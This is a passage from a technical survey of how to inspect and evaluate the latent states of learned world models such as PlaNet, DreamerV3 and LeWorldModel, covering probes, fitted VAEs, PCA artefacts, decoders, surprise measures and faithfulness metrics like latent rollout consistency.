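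Hafner and colleagues also tested versions of the model with only the memory or only the random latent. Without the memory, information passes through a random draw at every step, so it is hard to keep for long. In their cart-pole task, the camera is fixed and the cart can leave the picture, so the model must then rely on its own record of where the cart is. Without the random latent, the model can represent only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. Both parts mattered on all six tasks, and the agent didn't learn at all without the random latent. Hafner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the task looks random to the agent because it can't see the whole starting state, and the noise may give the planner a safety margin.

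The complete agent scored 821 on the cart-pole swing-up, while the same planning method scored 850 with the true simulator. So 230 numbers were enough to control the cart-pole well, though an inspector can't tell from the score which of them hold the pole's angle.

The loss is the ELBO again, summed over time, but its KL term compares the encoder's distribution with the memory's prediction instead of a standard Gaussian. In the earlier example, a cart position encoded with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 had a KL divergence of 2.31 nats. If the memory already predicts exactly that distribution, the divergence is zero. If the memory predicts the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.2, the divergence is 0.32 nats, which measures the information the image added. A coordinate with zero KL divergence may therefore be fully informative, so KL divergence no longer works as a test for posterior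 collapse. PlaNet's loss also excludes the first 3 nats of KL divergence at each step, so small amounts of new information are not penalized.

New information from an image can enter PlaNet only through $z_t$, which is sampled from the encoder's distribution. It can then stay in the memory $h_t$, which is also a direct input to the decoder. The inequality for built-in latents therefore holds for $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, and a quantity missing from $z_t$ may still affect the forecast through $h_t$.

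#### From Gaussian to categorical latents

PlaNet's successors, the Dreamer agents, kept this structure. DreamerV2, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), replaced the Gaussian latent with categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed list. *DreamingV2* (2022), a related agent that learns without reconstructing images, uses a similar format, with 32 variables that each have 32 possible values. It stores each variable as 32 digits, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the latent has 1,024 digits but can hold at most $32 \times \log_2 32 = 160$ bits, or about 111 nats.

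Reparameterisation doesn't work when a latent is chosen from a list of discrete values, so DreamerV2 uses straight-through gradients. The forward pass uses the chosen value, and the backward pass computes gradients as if the vector of probabilities had been used in its place. These gradients are biased but easy to compute.

Hafner and colleagues also changed the balance within the KL term, which pulls the prediction towards the encoder's output and the encoder's output towards the prediction. Early in training the predictions are poor, and pulling the encoder towards them would damage the latent. They therefore weighted the pull on the prediction at 0.8 and the pull on the encoder at 0.2. The networks that choose actions take the memory and latent together as input, but training them does not change the world model. The contents of DreamerV2's latent therefore depend on images, rewards and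 the ends of episodes, and the action-choosing networks affect them only through the experience the agent collects.

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) uses the small version of DreamerV3, which has 512 memory units and 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each. Together these make a latent of 1,536 numbers, the same length as the DreamerV3 latent in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's cart-pole tests. A third of these numbers are memory, but the proportion changes with model size. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the memory grows from 1,024 units in the smallest model to 12,288 in the largest, while the number of categorical variables stays the same. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn inside a latent world model.

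Categorical latents have to be inspected differently because they have no continuous coordinate to vary. If one variable with 32 values divided a two-metre rail evenly, each value would represent about 6 centimetres of cart position. Two such variables together could distinguish 1,024 positions about 2 millimetres apart, but neither would necessarily be interpretable on its own.

### Prediction without images

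A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the next latent without reconstructing an image. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWM, a JEPA small enough to train on a single graphics processor and the model that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested. Its encoder divides a frame of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches and processes them with a vision transformer, a network that can use information from all the other patches when processing each one. The transformer produces a summary vector of 192 numbers, and one more layer turns this into the latent. A second transformer, the predictor, predicts the next latent from the actions and the latents of up to three recent frames.

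The training loss has two terms:

$$L = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

With only the first term, the encoder could reach zero prediction error by mapping every image to the same latent. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the whole batch of latents, $Z$, towards a Gaussian. Maes and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and trained on recorded images and actions without rewards.

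Each latent comes from a single frame, so motion appears only in the change from one latent to the next. The predictor receives a window of latents containing up to 576 numbers in total. An inspector who searched only one latent for the angular velocity would wrongly conclude that the model has no access to it.

LeWorldModel's planner uses only the latents. It encodes an image of the goal, tries 300 action sequences at a time, and keeps those whose final predicted latent is closest to the goal's. Two situations with the same latent get the same score, so a detail missing from the latent can't affect the plan. This makes the latent easier to audit than PlaNet's.

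Maes and colleagues trained a decoder after training the world model, to see what the representation contained. Its input is the summary vector from just before the encoder's last layer, which is not quite the same vector the predictor uses. When they decoded rollouts of a robot arm moving a cube, the images kept the layout of the scene and the cube's movement but lost details such as the angle of the gripper. The latent is the likelier cause of this loss, because probes also recovered rotations poorly, though a decoder trained afterwards can also blur such details.

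The table compares the built-in designs. The last column gives the distribution towards which training pushes the latent.

| Model | Memory | Latent | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing agent | 256 numbers | 32 numbers | Standard Gaussian, for each image |
| PlaNet | 200 numbers | 30 numbers | The memory's own prediction |
| DreamerV3, small | 512 numbers | 32 variables of 32 values | The memory's own prediction |
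| LeWorldModel | None; up to three recent latents | 192 numbers | Gaussian, for the batch as a whole |

### Latents fitted to a finished network

An inspector who wants four or five numbers to plot can fit a second, smaller latent to the activations, since none of these designs provides them. Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection* on the controller of a simulated robot arm that picks up a block. Two layers with 256 units in total first extract features from the controller's input. Other networks use those features to approach the block, grasp it and retract the arm, and to choose which of these behaviours comes next.

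Pitsillos and colleagues ran the robot for 2,000 episodes, recorded the 256 activations and trained a VAE to reconstruct them from a latent of 50 numbers. They then plotted the latents in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and coloured each point by the robot's behaviour. The behaviours were not clearly separated, as points for approaching merged into points for grasping, which merged into points for retracting. Pitsillos and colleagues interpret this pattern as a trace of the order in which the behaviours occur.

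A simpler explanation is that the arm and the block are in nearly the same positions when the approach ends and the grasp begins, so the activations should be similar whatever the network represents about its behaviour. The lack of clusters isn't evidence of a bad fit either, because a smooth movement should produce a continuous path in the plot. The plot isn't enough to tell which reading is right, and even clear gaps would have been weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances.

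In a second experiment, Pitsillos and colleagues tested whether the latent had kept the information the controller needed by training the part that chooses behaviours on the 50 latent means instead of the original features. It reached about 80 percent success after around 700 episodes, compared with 2,000 for the original design, though its success rate was slightly lower than the original's. Adding the encoder's 50 variances to the input reduced the training needed to about 600 episodes.

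Fifty numbers were therefore enough for the controller to select behaviour. But Pitsillos and colleagues kept training the VAE's encoder along with the controller in these experiments, so the latent became a built-in part of a new network. Its success is only weak evidence that it had accurately described the original, finished network.

The robot's network chooses actions but doesn't predict its surroundings, so it isn't a world model. Chen and colleagues came closer with their video predictor, but their second autoencoder wasn't a VAE. Neither study fitted a VAE to a world model's activations, so the case for doing so rests on analogy.

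#### The example from neuroscience

The most developed use of fitted VAEs is in neuroscience. *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (Pandarinath et al., 2018) introduced LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems), which summarises the electrical spikes of many brain cells recorded at once. LFADS fits a starting state and a rule of change that together account for a whole trial, whereas a frame-by-frame VAE would compress each moment separately.

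A recurrent encoder reads all the spikes in a trial and outputs a Gaussian distribution for the starting state of a second recurrent network, the generator. As the generator runs forward from that state, a small set of factors, each a weighted sum of the generator's units, determines each cell's firing rate at each moment. Training makes the recorded spikes probable under these rates, while a KL term keeps the starting states close to a prior. Another network can feed inputs to the generator during the trial to account for events that the starting state could not determine. In recordings from monkeys making reaching movements, the inferred firing rates predicted hand movement better than smoothed spike counts did.

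A world model is easier to study than a brain because an inspector can record every unit without noise, replay the same episode as often as needed, and write altered activations back. The generator would need the actions as inputs, because each push on the cart changes what follows. The generator is also a trained dynamical system with its own regularities so, as with brain recordings, a smooth trajectory in its factors may partly come from the generator and not from the network under study.

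### How to fit a latent and test it

Fitting a latent to a world model takes five steps, here with a Dreamer-style model of the cart-pole as the example:

1. Collect activations. The vector $v$ should include everything the forecast depends on, which means both memory and latent here. The recordings should cover rollouts as well as real episodes, and falls as well as successful balancing.
2. Choose the size of the new latent, from an estimate of the intrinsic dimension or by training several sizes. Pitsillos and colleagues used a single size, 50.
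3. Train the VAE with activations in place of images, from several random starting points.
4. Check the reconstruction $\hat v$ on episodes that the VAE has not seen. Holding out single frames is too lenient, because the frame before or after is almost identical.
5. Replace $v$ with $\hat v$ inside the world model, let it predict without new images, and compare the forecast with that of an unaltered run.

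Step 4 can't replace step 5. Suppose the activations vary along three directions, with the earlier example's variances of 9 for the lamp, 1 for the cart and 0.04 for the pole. A VAE that drops the pole still reconstructs 99.6 percent of the variance. But if the forecast of a fall depends on the pole direction, putting the reconstruction back ruins the forecast. A VAE can also reconstruct the activations badly and barely change the forecast, because the activity it leaves out has no effect on any prediction.

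For step 5, let $F_k(v)$ be the forecast $k$ steps after the replacement, under the same actions and the same random draws. The damage is

$$\Delta_k = \|F_k(\hat v) - F_k(v)\|.$$

An inspector can judge how much a VAE's reconstruction $\hat v$ damages the forecast by comparing it with a random error of the same size as $\hat v - v$, added to the original activations $v$. The random error shows how sensitive the forecast is to any disturbance. If the reconstruction does at least as much damage as random errors do, the VAE has probably lost something the model uses. Replacing the activations at every step is a stricter test than replacing them once, because the losses can build up.

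A small $\Delta_k$ is good evidence that the fitted latent and its decoder together preserve what the forecast needs, at least in the situations the inspector tried. But the decoder may supply some of that information itself. If the cart always moves right when the pole leans right in the recordings, the decoder can infer the lean from the cart's motion, although the latent doesn't store it separately. The replacement then succeeds on similar recordings and fails when someone knocks the pole the other way. Tests should include episodes that break the usual pattern, such as ones with random pushes.

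### A narrow latent is not a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders also learn from the activations of a finished network, and researchers often use them to interpret language models. But they are wide where a VAE's latent is narrow. A narrow VAE might describe 1,536 activations with five numbers, all of which change from frame to frame. A sparse autoencoder might use 10,000 units, of which perhaps 30 are active in any one frame. In a common version the loss is

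$$\|v - \hat v\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $f_i \ge 0$ is the activity of unit $i$. The number of units is not the constraint here; the penalty falls on activity.

The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose the cart hits the end of the rail in one frame out of 1,000, and the impact changes the activations by one unit in a direction of its own. The variance along that direction is only about 0.001. A linear VAE with a threshold of 0.1 drops it, because the coordinate would add a penalty in every frame but be useful in very few. A sparse autoencoder incurs a penalty only when the unit is active. In a frame with an impact, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With any $\lambda$ below 2, using the unit reduces the loss however rare the impact is, although the training data must contain enough examples for the network to learn it.

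A drawback of sparse autoencoders is that they may split a continuous quantity across many units. The pole's angle, for example, may be divided among dozens of units, each active over a small range, so the number of units doesn't reveal how many variables the system has. A narrow latent is better for plotting how the cart-pole's state changes over time, but a sparse autoencoder is worth trying when looking for an unusual condition that nobody thought to probe for.

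## Ways of reading a latent

Whether a latent is built in or fitted afterwards, an inspector has to turn its numbers into something a person can check against the world, such as a picture, plot, measurement or sentence. Most ways of doing this add a second trained network, which contains information from its own training, so the inspector has to work out how much of the reading came from the latent and how much from the second network.

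### Moving one coordinate

Bairouk and colleagues' driving tool changes one coordinate of a latent at a time and decodes each result. An inspector can do the same with any world model that has a decoder. If the cart slides along the rail as the coordinate increases, the coordinate affects where the decoder draws the cart, though it may affect other things too. The method needs no labels or extra training.

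The weakness of changing one coordinate at a time is that the new latent may not match any possible situation. Suppose two coordinates store the sine and cosine of the pole's angle. In every real frame, their squares add up to 1. When the pole is upright, the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so raising only the sine to 0.8 makes the sum of squares 1.64, which no angle can produce. The decoder was not trained on such latents, so a bent or doubled pole in its output is not evidence of how the model represents real poles. Moving from the latent of one real frame towards that of a similar frame is safer, because the path stays closer to latents that the encoder produces.

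A single decoded frame also can't show velocity. If a coordinate holds the pole's angular velocity, changing it may leave the frame unchanged, and the inspector might conclude that the coordinate does nothing. The effect appears only in a rollout, where an extra radian per second moves the pole nearly 6 degrees in a tenth of a second, so it helps to decode several predicted steps after each change.

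### Plotting in two dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the recorded latents vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance. The inspector plots each latent along these two directions and colours the points by a known quantity, such as the cart's position. The plot can leave out most of the variance. If SIGReg fully succeeded in making LeWM's 192 coordinates an isotropic Gaussian, every direction would have the same variance, and any two directions at right angles would capture about 1 percent of the total.

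Two models' latents can look different in a PCA plot yet record a property about equally well. *Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026) compares LeWM with a variant that also learns to match each latent with the action and latent that follow it, and each action with the latents on either side of it. When a robot arm moved a cube, linear probes distinguished closed from open grippers equally well in both models. Given one frame of each kind, they ranked the pair correctly 98.8 percent of the time. The PCA plots suggest that the variant represents the gripper better, because frames with a closed gripper form one compact region for the variant but separate regions for LeWM. However, this difference reflects which directions had the most variance in each model.

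For a gear-assembly task, Zu and colleagues replaced PCA with a linear projection fitted to success and failure labels. This projection can be plotted like PCA, but it works like a probe because the fit selects a direction that separates the labelled points. A clear gap between successes and failures in the plot therefore means little unless it also appears in episodes left out of the fit.

Maes and colleagues used t-SNE to plot latents from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane. They moved the agent and block over a grid of positions and report that the plot preserved neighbourhoods and relative positions. This is weak evidence of learning, since t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and even an untrained encoder would probably map nearly identical images to similar latents. Making the same plot for an untrained encoder would show how much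 of this structure came from training.

#### Loops that are not in the system

PCA is most misleading when the inspector plots a single trajectory. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied random walks in many dimensions, where each step goes in a new random direction and nothing oscillates. For a long walk, the position along the $k$-th principal component nevertheless follows a cosine wave very closely:

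$$c_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right), \qquad \text{share of variance} \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

where $T$ is the length of the walk. A random walk spreads most between its beginning and its end, so the first component runs roughly from one to the other. The second separates the middle of the walk from both ends, and later components divide it more finely.

The first two components hold 61 and 15 percent of the variance. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself to form a loop. Pure noise can therefore produce a clean curve in two components that explain 76 percent of the variance. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) describes such waves in data that are merely smooth over time.

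Latent trajectories are often smooth. Maes and colleagues compared the directions of successive steps in LeWM's latents and found that the paths became straighter during training, although no term in the loss rewards this. Because of this smoothness, a cart drifting slowly along its rail could produce a wave in the plot that an inspector mistakes for the swinging of the pole.

Cutting the recording in half helps to tell a real swing from a phantom wave. A real swing that lasts 50 frames still lasts 50 frames in the shorter recording, whereas the period of a phantom wave halves because it depends on the recording length $T$. The inspector can also repeat the analysis on artificial random walks as long and as smooth as the real trajectory.

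### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe measures how accurately a variable can be predicted from the latent, while a plot gives only a visual impression. The inspector should score the probe on episodes left out of its training. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates plus a constant. A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also recover variables encoded along curves or in nonlinear combinations of coordinates.

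Maes and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on Push-T for LeWM and two other world models. PLDM is an earlier JEPA that also learns its encoder from scratch, and DINO-WM uses a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect.

| Quantity | Probe | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
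| Agent location | Linear | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Agent location | MLP | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Block location | Linear | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| Block location | MLP | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Block angle | Linear | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
| Block angle | MLP | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

The linear and MLP probes differ most on the block's angle. In LeWM, the squared error was 0.187 with the linear probe and 0.021 with the MLP. The latent therefore encodes the angle fairly precisely, but not linearly.

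Some of that gap may come from how the inspector encodes the target. Suppose a latent stores the sine and cosine of an angle exactly, and the angle is equally likely to take any value in a full turn. The best linear prediction of the angle correlates with the true angle at only 0.78, because the angle jumps at the end of the turn. A linear probe for the sine and cosine would reach a correlation of 1 on the same latent. For the cart-pole, it is safer to probe the sine and cosine of the pole's angle.

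A powerful enough MLP probe could compute the angle from the raw image, so a high score shows only that information about the angle survived the encoder, not that the encoder organised it. However, the model's own predictor is also nonlinear and may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

#### Controls

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, taking the true positions from the console's memory. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Zhang measured $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that the probe predicts. An $R^2$ of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

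In Breakout, a linear probe for the paddle's position scored 0.9994 on IRIS and 0.9989 on the raw pixels, so the paddle result is weak evidence about what IRIS learned. The ball's horizontal position is better evidence, because the probe scored 0.85 on IRIS and −1.31 on the pixels. Probes on an untrained model also scored well below zero. But a well-regularised probe with no useful information should predict the average and score about 0, so these negative scores suggest overfitting. Zhang used the same regularisation strength for every linear probe, and tuning it for each input would have made the controls more convincing.

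The gap between linear and MLP probes can also depend on the layer and the game. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 in Breakout and an MLP scored 0.91. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95. An inspector who tried only a linear probe on that layer in Breakout would have wrongly reported that it no longer encoded the ball's horizontal position.

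#### What low and high scores can hide

Low scores on both probes suggest that the latent lacks the quantity, but the camera may never have shown it. Probing a second encoder on the same frames helps to check this. On the robot-arm task, Maes and colleagues probed LeWM's latent for the gripper's rotation and found correlations of only 0.12 with the linear probe and 0.21 with the MLP. DINO-WM reached 0.83 and 0.92, so the images do show the rotation and LeWM's latent mostly lost it. All three models did poorly on the cube's own rotation, perhaps partly because a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn.

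A probe can score well by exploiting regularities in the recordings. DINO-WM encodes each image separately, and a single image can't show how fast the arm's joints are moving, yet an MLP predicted their velocity from the latents with a correlation of 0.85. A fixed procedure controlled the arm in the recordings, so the probe presumably learned which movements usually accompany which poses. It could fail on an arm that moved differently, even with the same encoder. A probe for the pole's velocity could likewise rely on regularities in recordings of a skilled controller.

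A good probe score does not guarantee good planning. In TwoRoom, a task in which an agent moves between two rooms, Maes and colleagues probed LeWM and PLDM for the agent's position and obtained a correlation of 0.996 for both, but PLDM planned better. Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening in the model.

### Decoders trained afterwards

A decoder trained on a frozen latent shows the whole scene at once, including things nobody thought to probe. LeWM's diagnostic decoder turns 192 numbers into an image with 150,528 values. Anything that stays the same from frame to frame, such as the table and the lighting, can come entirely from the decoder's weights, so a convincing image is weaker evidence than it seems of what the latent contains.

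The decoder can also fill in details that change from frame to frame. Suppose a latent has lost the direction the pole leans, and 95 percent of the training frames lean right. A decoder trained to minimise squared error will draw the average, which is an almost solid pole leaning right, even when the real one leans left. If left and right were equally common, it would draw two faint poles, and the inspector would notice the problem. A generative decoder trained to produce realistic images could draw one sharp pole in either case.

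Retraining the decoder with the latents shuffled among the frames shows what it can draw without information from the latent. Only the improvement over those pictures comes from the latent. To check a single detail without the decoder, the inspector can encode two images that differ only in that detail. If their latents are almost identical, the encoder has dropped the detail. This test would be useful for the rollouts in which LeWM's decoded images lost the angle of the gripper, because a gripper covers few pixels and drawing it badly adds little to the decoder's training error.

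Training the decoder along with the world model would give a different reading, because the reconstruction loss changes the latent. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWM, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 percent. They suggest that the loss makes the encoder store visual details that aren't needed for control.

### Decoding to a labelled map

A decoder can draw a map with named categories instead of a photographic image. In Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), an agent driving in a simulated city compresses camera and lidar (laser ranging) data into a latent, and a decoder turns the latent into a bird's-eye map of the road, the route, nearby vehicles and the agent's own car. An inspector can compare this map with the simulator's true map and quickly see whether a vehicle is missing or in the wrong lane.

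The map can show only the categories its designers chose. If they gave the decoder no label for a fallen branch, the map will show clear road even if the latent encodes the branch. The decoder can also learn common road layouts and draw a plausible junction from little evidence. Because Chen, Li and Tomizuka trained the decoder along with the latent, the map's accuracy shows what a latent can hold when it is trained to produce a map, not what an ordinary driving model's latent holds.

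Average scores hide small omissions. On a map of 64 × 64 cells, a pedestrian who covers four cells makes up 0.1 percent of the area, so a decoder that erases every pedestrian could still label 99.9 percent of the cells correctly. The inspector should count missed objects separately for each category.

### Translating plans into words

Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, trained a transformer to describe sequences of DreamerV3 latents in sentences. Their method, Somniloquy, lets an agent describe a planned sequence of actions and its expected results before acting. A hand-written program, the narrator, generated the training sentences from the simulator's true states. The transformer received only latents as input.

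To test a translation, Barker and Leonetti had the model plan 16 steps and translated the plan. They then carried out the plan in the simulator and compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. They measured the overlap with BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of one to four words and ranges from 0 to 1. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, but lower and less stable in a simulated kitchen.

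BLEU treats all words alike, so a 40-word description with one wrong word in the middle still scores about 0.93. Barker and Leonetti motivate the work with a hospital robot that announces a dose of medicine, where the wrong word might be the dose.

When a translation doesn't match the outcome, the model may have predicted wrongly, or the translator may have misdescribed a correct prediction. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. Translating latents encoded from real frames would help, because those involve no long forecast. If translations are accurate for real frames but wrong for rollouts, the forecast is more likely at fault, although predicted latents may also be unfamiliar to the translator. A match doesn't prove that the model predicted correctly, since a translator trained on true states can learn to correct the model's regular mistakes, as a probe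 can.

Their most persuasive evidence comes from using the translator as a reward. In a small grid world, they trained agents entirely inside the frozen model and rewarded them when the translation contained a goal, such as going to the red key. Agents trained this way tend to exploit any gap between the description and the facts, yet for all four goals they succeeded every time in the real environment after 100 updates. A fixed grid world offers few gaps to exploit, so the result may not carry over to richer settings. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, turning an instruction into latent subgoals for a planner.

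By default, Somniloquy lets the translation loss change the world model. Barker and Leonetti also tested a version that blocks this, and the translations were about equally good. That version is better for inspection because its translations describe the model as it would have been without the translator.

### Surprise at impossible events

Measuring surprise requires no labels or extra network. The inspector shows the model an event and compares what the model predicted with what it then encoded. For LeWM, surprise is the difference between the predicted and encoded latents. For Dreamer-style models, it is the KL divergence between the distribution from the encoder and the one predicted from memory.

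Maes and colleagues tested LeWM on TwoRoom, Push-T and the robot-arm task. In some episodes an object suddenly jumped to a random place, and in others it changed colour. Jumps significantly raised LeWM's surprise in all three tasks. Colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Maes and colleagues interpret this to mean that LeWM is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

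The jumps are an easy test. Even a model that always predicted no change would give them a high surprise score, because the new latent would be far from the old one. A harder test would use an event in which every frame resembles the one before but the motion breaks a physical law, such as a pole that slowly rises without a push. The inspector could then compare the model's surprise score with that of a predictor that copies the last latent or continues the latent's current motion.

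Low surprise is ambiguous too. LeWM may represent colour but give it little weight, or its latent may barely record colour. If two images have the same latent, the model's surprise is the same for both, however different they look. Low surprise also does not prove that information is missing. DINO-WM's surprise did not rise significantly when the cube jumped, even though a linear probe recovered the cube's position from its latents with a correlation of 0.991.

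Surprise can also be high for reasons unrelated to physics. A flickering lamp is unpredictable, so a latent that records its brightness will produce surprise in every frame, which can hide a small but important error about the pole.

### Shared tools

Researchers usually rewrite these methods for each world model. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the existing tools for recording and changing activations, which are built for transformer language models and don't handle actions or rollouts. Their open-source library, WorldModelLens, has one interface for several model families. To connect a model, a programmer writes four functions to create an initial state, encode an observation, advance the state and sample a latent. The programmer also lists which optional parts the model has, such as a decoder or a reward predictor, so that the library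 can skip analyses the model doesn't support.

The library records activations by name and time step, and can replay an episode with some of them changed. An inspector needs these functions to change a velocity coordinate and follow its effect through a rollout. The library also includes linear probes, sparse autoencoders and a measure of surprise. Challagundla and colleagues wrote code to connect it to Dreamer, PlaNet, TD-MPC2 and IRIS, but demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions. It is therefore unclear how well the library works for inspecting an agent's plans.

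Using the same code to probe two models doesn't by itself make their scores comparable. A linear probe has 192 inputs on LeWM's latent and 1,536 on the small DreamerV3's, so with the same number of labelled frames it can overfit more easily on DreamerV3. A fair comparison requires enough data for the larger probe and regularisation chosen separately for each.

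## What makes a latent faithful, and how this is measured

An inspector who has read a latent successfully may want to call it faithful, but that word can stand for four different claims:

1. A decoder can reconstruct the observation from the latent.
2. A probe can read the environment state from it.
3. The latent changes from step to step as the environment does.
4. The model's forecasts, or an agent's actions, depend on what the latent holds.

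None of these guarantees the next. The fitted VAE that left out the pole still reconstructed 99.6 percent of the variance. A latent that contains the exact state at every step will pass any probe, but if the dynamics model has the wrong value for gravity, the pole in its rollouts will fall at the wrong speed. An agent may have a dynamics model that forecasts well but choose its actions from the current latent alone. Reconstruction also isn't necessary for the rest, since LeWM trains without it.

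### Two conditions for a faithful latent

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if its latent keeps the full environment state and changes in step with the true dynamics. To state this exactly, let $r(s)$ be the latent that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$, so that $r$ combines the camera with the encoder. The model is faithful if

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

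and if $r$ is injective, which means that two different states never produce the same latent.

The equation is called dynamics equivariance. Suppose the pole leans 12 degrees and the cart gets a push to the right. An inspector could wait one step and encode the new image, or encode the current image and run the dynamics model for one step. If the model is faithful, both methods give the same vector.

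Neither condition is enough on its own. An encoder that maps every image to the same latent satisfies the equation, because a constant is easy to predict. So does an encoder that keeps only the energy of a pendulum swinging without friction or pushes. The energy stays constant however hard the pendulum swings, so a dynamics model that copies the latent forward is exactly right, but the latent doesn't show where the arm is. Injectivity excludes both cases, but by itself it doesn't constrain the dynamics.

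The definition doesn't require readable coordinates. A latent that stores $p+\theta$ and $p-\theta$ instead of the cart's position and the pole's angle can be faithful, and so can one that transforms them nonlinearly, as long as the dynamics model uses the same coordinates. The definition also doesn't depend on reward. Some older definitions of a good abstraction let a model drop information about the state, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want a model that can serve any task in the same environment. An agent may need much less information about the state for its own task, so a model that fails the definition may still be adequate for that task.

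For the cart-pole, $r$ can be injective only if the encoder receives enough earlier frames to infer the velocities. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, explicitly requires enough frames that no two states produce the same history.

### Latent rollout consistency

Nobody can check the equation for every state, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure how badly it fails on recorded episodes. For each episode $e$, they encode the start and let the model predict $H$ steps ahead under the recorded actions, which gives $\hat z_{e,H}$. They also encode what the camera recorded up to that step, which gives $z_{e,H}$. Latent rollout consistency compares the two:

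$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \|z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\|^2}{\sum_e \|z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\|^2},$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average latent at that step across episodes. (They compute an $R^2$ for each coordinate and weight it by the coordinate's variance, which comes to the same fraction.) A score of 100 percent means exact prediction at that horizon. Zero means that the rollout does no better than always guessing the average latent, and negative scores are worse than that. The calculation uses only observations, actions and the model itself, so an auditor can run it without knowing the true state or the physics.

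Because LRC weights each coordinate by its variance, a model could miss the pole's lean entirely and still have an LRC above 99 percent, as with the fitted VAE's reconstruction score. Rescaling a coordinate also changes its weight, so two models with different latents can have the same LRC without forecasting equally well. This problem affects LeWM less if SIGReg succeeds in giving its coordinates similar variances.

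A more basic limit is that LRC compares a model's predictions with the same model's encodings. The pendulum latent that held only energy would score 100 percent. In the cart-pole tests, LeWM with a single input frame reached 79.4 percent at 10 steps, although the velocities read from its latent were no better than guesses. Positions change so little over 10 steps that a model can score well mostly by predicting that they stay the same. An LRC score is therefore more informative alongside the score of a persistence baseline, which predicts no change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also train probes to check what the latent holds. Good probe scores support injectivity but can't prove it, because a probe's average error can be low even if the encoder maps a few different states to the same latent.

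If the environment has real noise, even a perfect model scores below 100 percent. DreamerV3 also adds its own randomness, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran 500 random rollouts from each starting latent and scored their average.

Schmidt and colleagues added a second measure, equivariance accuracy, because a trivial latent can get a high LRC. They put the encoding of the true future among 512 wrong candidates and count how often it is closest to the prediction. Guessing would succeed about 0.2 percent of the time. The two measures can disagree widely. One of their cart-pole models had an LRC of 88.9 percent at one second but picked out the true future only 37 percent of the time. A nonlinear probe recovered only 38.9 percent of the state's variance from that model's latent. Another model, trained to predict just one step ahead, had an LRC of 0, even though the probe recovered 64.4 percent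 of the variance.

### Three failures built on purpose

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested which measure detects which fault on cart-pole controllers they built without a learned world model. A planner tries 50 random action sequences in the true simulator, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. They then added noise to a single part of this system at 15 strengths, from none to half the typical size of each variable.

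In the first case, described earlier, the representation is the true state and the transitions are noisy. LRC falls along with the reward, while probe scores stay perfect.

The next experiment keeps the noisy transitions but passes the state through an invertible nonlinear mixing function. A linear probe now does poorly even without noise, when the model is exactly faithful, so an inspector who used only that probe would reject a good model. Using only a nonlinear probe would lead the inspector to accept a bad model, because that probe stays perfect even when the forecasts are bad. The reward again follows LRC.

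The last case has exact transitions and a noisy encoder. A small error in the starting latent grows during the rollout, so LRC falls sharply. Probes still score well, and the agent can still earn a high reward, probably because the planner gets a newly encoded state before each decision. A low LRC therefore doesn't show that an agent will fail, or whether the encoder or the dynamics model caused the error.

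### Three world models on three simple systems

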